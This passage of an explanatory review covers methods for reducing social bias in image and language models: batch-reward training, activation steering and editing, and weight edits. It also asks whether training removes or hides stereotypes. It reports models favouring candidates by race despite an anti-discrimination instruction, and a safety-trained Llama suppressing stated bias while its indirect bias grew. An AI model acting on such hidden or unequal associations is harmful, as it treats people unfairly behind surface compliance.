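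If a picture belongs to exactly one group, and the model draws group d with probability q(d), the expected number of groups in a set of k pictures is

Σ [1 − (1 − q(d))ᵏ].

With two groups and two pictures per set, an average of 0.99 + 0.19 = 1.18 groups appear in each set if the model's pictures are split 90–10, and 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5 if they are split evenly. Training therefore pushes the model towards an even split. With one picture per set (k = 1), the average is 1 whatever the split, so training doesn't favour an even one.

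The researchers tested this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with five perceived racial groups. They trained it on 1,080 variations of "a photo of the face of a person", scoring sets of five, and tested it on 200 occupations with 16 pictures each. An independent classifier, FairFace, labelled the test pictures. The last column, calculated from the published scores, shows the share of pictures that would have to change for all five groups to appear equally often.

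| Training | Fairness score | Pictures that would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 40% |
| Each picture scored alone | 0.52 | 38% |
| Rewards based on group counts | 0.56 | 35% |
| Best score for each group in a set | 0.77 | 18% |

The gain held with two other automatic evaluators, and on the pictures where all three classified the person's race the same way. Measures of quality and of how well pictures matched their prompts rose slightly, but one of the quality measures, PickScore, is itself biased when scoring pictures of people. The model didn't start adding people to pictures made from 80 prompts that had none.

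These scores pool pictures from all 200 occupations, which can hide imbalances within each one. Only 19% of batches, each with 16 pictures of the same occupation, included all five groups. That was up from 9% before training, but it would be 86% if every group were equally likely to appear in each picture. Much of the remaining bias probably lies in which groups appear in which jobs.

The training's effect also depended on how the prompts were worded. The score rose by 0.28 on test prompts that used nearly the same phrasing as the training prompts, "a photo of the face of a". It rose by only about 0.11 when Onoda and colleagues changed the phrasing to "a professional headshot of a", "a portrait of a" or "a candid photo of a … at work". Each result comes from a single training run.

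Results for gender were less consistent. In another generator, FLUX.1-dev, training on neutral prompts didn't improve the gender balance of occupations, because the model's pictures of an unspecified "person" leaned towards one gender and its pictures of workers towards the other. Training on occupation prompts did improve the balance. A developer who trains on the wrong prompts could therefore fail to correct the skew that users complain about, even while correcting one they rarely see.

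The method needs a classifier for every group, and the classifier's mistakes become part of the training signal. In a separate test, the classifier used in training labelled 212 of 500 White faces as Latino. The method also needs a target, which here was equal shares. It can't add kinds of people that the model never generates, because training can only reward pictures that appear in a batch.

### Editing and steering internal representations

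A language model converts each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and recalculates these numbers at every layer. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to directions in these activations. Moving an activation along a gender direction, for instance, makes the model treat the text as more male or more female.

*Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes a basic version of the method. The researchers run biased and neutral sentences through a model and train a simple classifier, called a probe, on each layer's activations. If the probe can distinguish the two kinds of sentence, that layer contains usable information about bias. The researchers then calculate a steering vector by subtracting the average activation for biased sentences from the average for neutral ones. Adding this vector to the model's activations as it generates text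 makes its output more like the neutral examples.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used a related method on hiring decisions. They didn't want to push the model in either direction, so they set the race and gender signals to a midpoint:

1. Run texts through the model that differ in whether the names suggest a White or a Black person, and average the activations for each group.
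2. Subtract one average from the other and rescale the result to get a race direction, u.
3. Calculate b, the value halfway between the two groups along that direction.
4. While the model reads a résumé, replace each activation v with v − (v·u − b)u.

Here v·u is the activation's value along the race direction. If that value averages 4 for White-associated names and 2 for Black-associated names, b is 3. The edit then sets the value to 3 for every piece of text and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers did this at every layer for both race and gender.

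They tested the edit on four open models, including Mistral Small and Gemma-2, using the realistic hiring prompts that had brought out bias. Before the edit, Mistral's interview rate was 11 percentage points higher for Black candidates, even though the prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. After the edit, the gaps were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5.

The edit also worked on cues that the researchers hadn't used to build it. They had found the directions using artificial scenarios and names, but they tested the edit on real résumés. In one test, they removed the usual clues to race and added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black institution, such as Howard University, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the Black institutions, and the edit removed most of the gap, which suggests that it didn't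 affect only names.

The method lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2, and 1.1 and 3.7 for two sizes of Gemma-3. Setting the race and gender values to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Because the method aims for equal treatment, it needs no target shares, but it does need labelled examples of each trait. The study covered only Black and White candidates, and only men and women.

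Other attempts have transferred less well to new settings. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) located race information in two small models making admissions and hiring decisions. In one model, replacing that information with an average worked best. According to Karvonen and Marks, this approach removed about half the bias and worked poorly when the prompt's format changed.

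#### Permanent edits

A developer can make an edit permanent by changing the model's weights. *BiasEdit* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains small helper networks to calculate changes to part of a language model. One loss reduces the model's preference for stereotyped sentences, and another preserves its other predictions. They report "little to no impact" on general capabilities. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) tested the same method and found that it reduced bias but significantly lowered every model's language-modelling score. The two papers promote competing methods, so neither account is disinterested.

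Image generators can be edited in similar ways. *ACE* (2025) reports 27% less gender bias, on average across several professions, than the best earlier editing method it tested. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, an older editing method called UCE raised Stable Diffusion 3.5's fairness index from 0.52 to 0.58 with almost no change in quality. Training with batch rewards raised the index more.

### Does training remove associations or hide them?

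A model that no longer produces a stereotype may have lost the association, or may only have learned not to express it in the situations that its training covered. In the second case, the association can still affect answers to prompts that nobody tested.

The formula for preference training favours the second possibility. For any β above zero, it multiplies the old probabilities by positive factors, so every output that was possible before remains possible. In principle, training with the opposite scores would restore the original distribution. But the formula describes outputs and doesn't determine how a network stores what it has learned.

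Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found more direct evidence of hiding. They compared the raw version of Meta's Llama 3 70B with the version Meta had trained further to follow instructions and behave safely. Some prompts asked whether the model agreed with a stereotype, such as a link between "black" and "revolver". Others asked it to match "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet".

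| Test | No bias | Raw model | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the stereotype when asked | 0% | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Makes the stereotyped match | 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Further training nearly eliminated the stated bias but made the indirect bias worse. To find out why, Sun and colleagues copied activations for "black" and "white" out of a smaller version of Llama 3 and had the model interpret them. Before the further training, the model interpreted them as race and colour about equally, but afterwards it interpreted them as colour. The researchers propose that the model suppresses stereotypes only when it recognises that a prompt is about race. To test this, they inserted activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" into the matching task, and stereotyped matches in the smaller model fell from 97% to 71%.

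This result may reflect the trained model's handling of "black" as a colour rather than a hidden belief about people. The model could match the word with guns because many guns are black, and with unpleasant words because English has phrases like "black mood". When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the trained model made the stereotyped match only 38.5% of the time, less than chance. But the colour's associations can't explain Hofmann and colleagues' dialect test, in which GPT-3.5 gave speakers of African American Language unfavourable adjectives although the prompts contained no word for race.

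Some evidence suggests that training can change a model more deeply than memorising a list of safe answers would. Batch training on faces of unspecified people also changed pictures of 200 occupations that weren't in the training prompts. But the gain shrank by more than half when the wording changed, so what the model had learned depended partly on how the prompt was phrased. The unlearning method in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* also had mixed results. It significantly reduced bias on question-answering tests, but bias remained much higher on questions whose text didn't settle the answer, where a model is most likely to rely on stereotypes.

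Editing can most clearly be said to remove something, because it erases the difference between two groups along a chosen direction before the model makes a decision. Karvonen and Marks removed the influence of race and gender on particular decisions, but they don't claim to have erased the concepts themselves. They note that an edited model might still associate nurses with caregiving, and through it with women.

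Their remedy reduced bias by making race less visible inside the model, nearly the opposite of what Sun and colleagues did. Both results make sense given the tasks. A decision about a résumé shouldn't depend on race, so a model that can't detect race is less likely to be biased by it. The matching task requires the model to use the words "black" and "white", and it can avoid the stereotype only if it recognises one. If a chatbot both screens résumés and writes stories about named characters, an edit that reduces bias in one task could increase it in the other.
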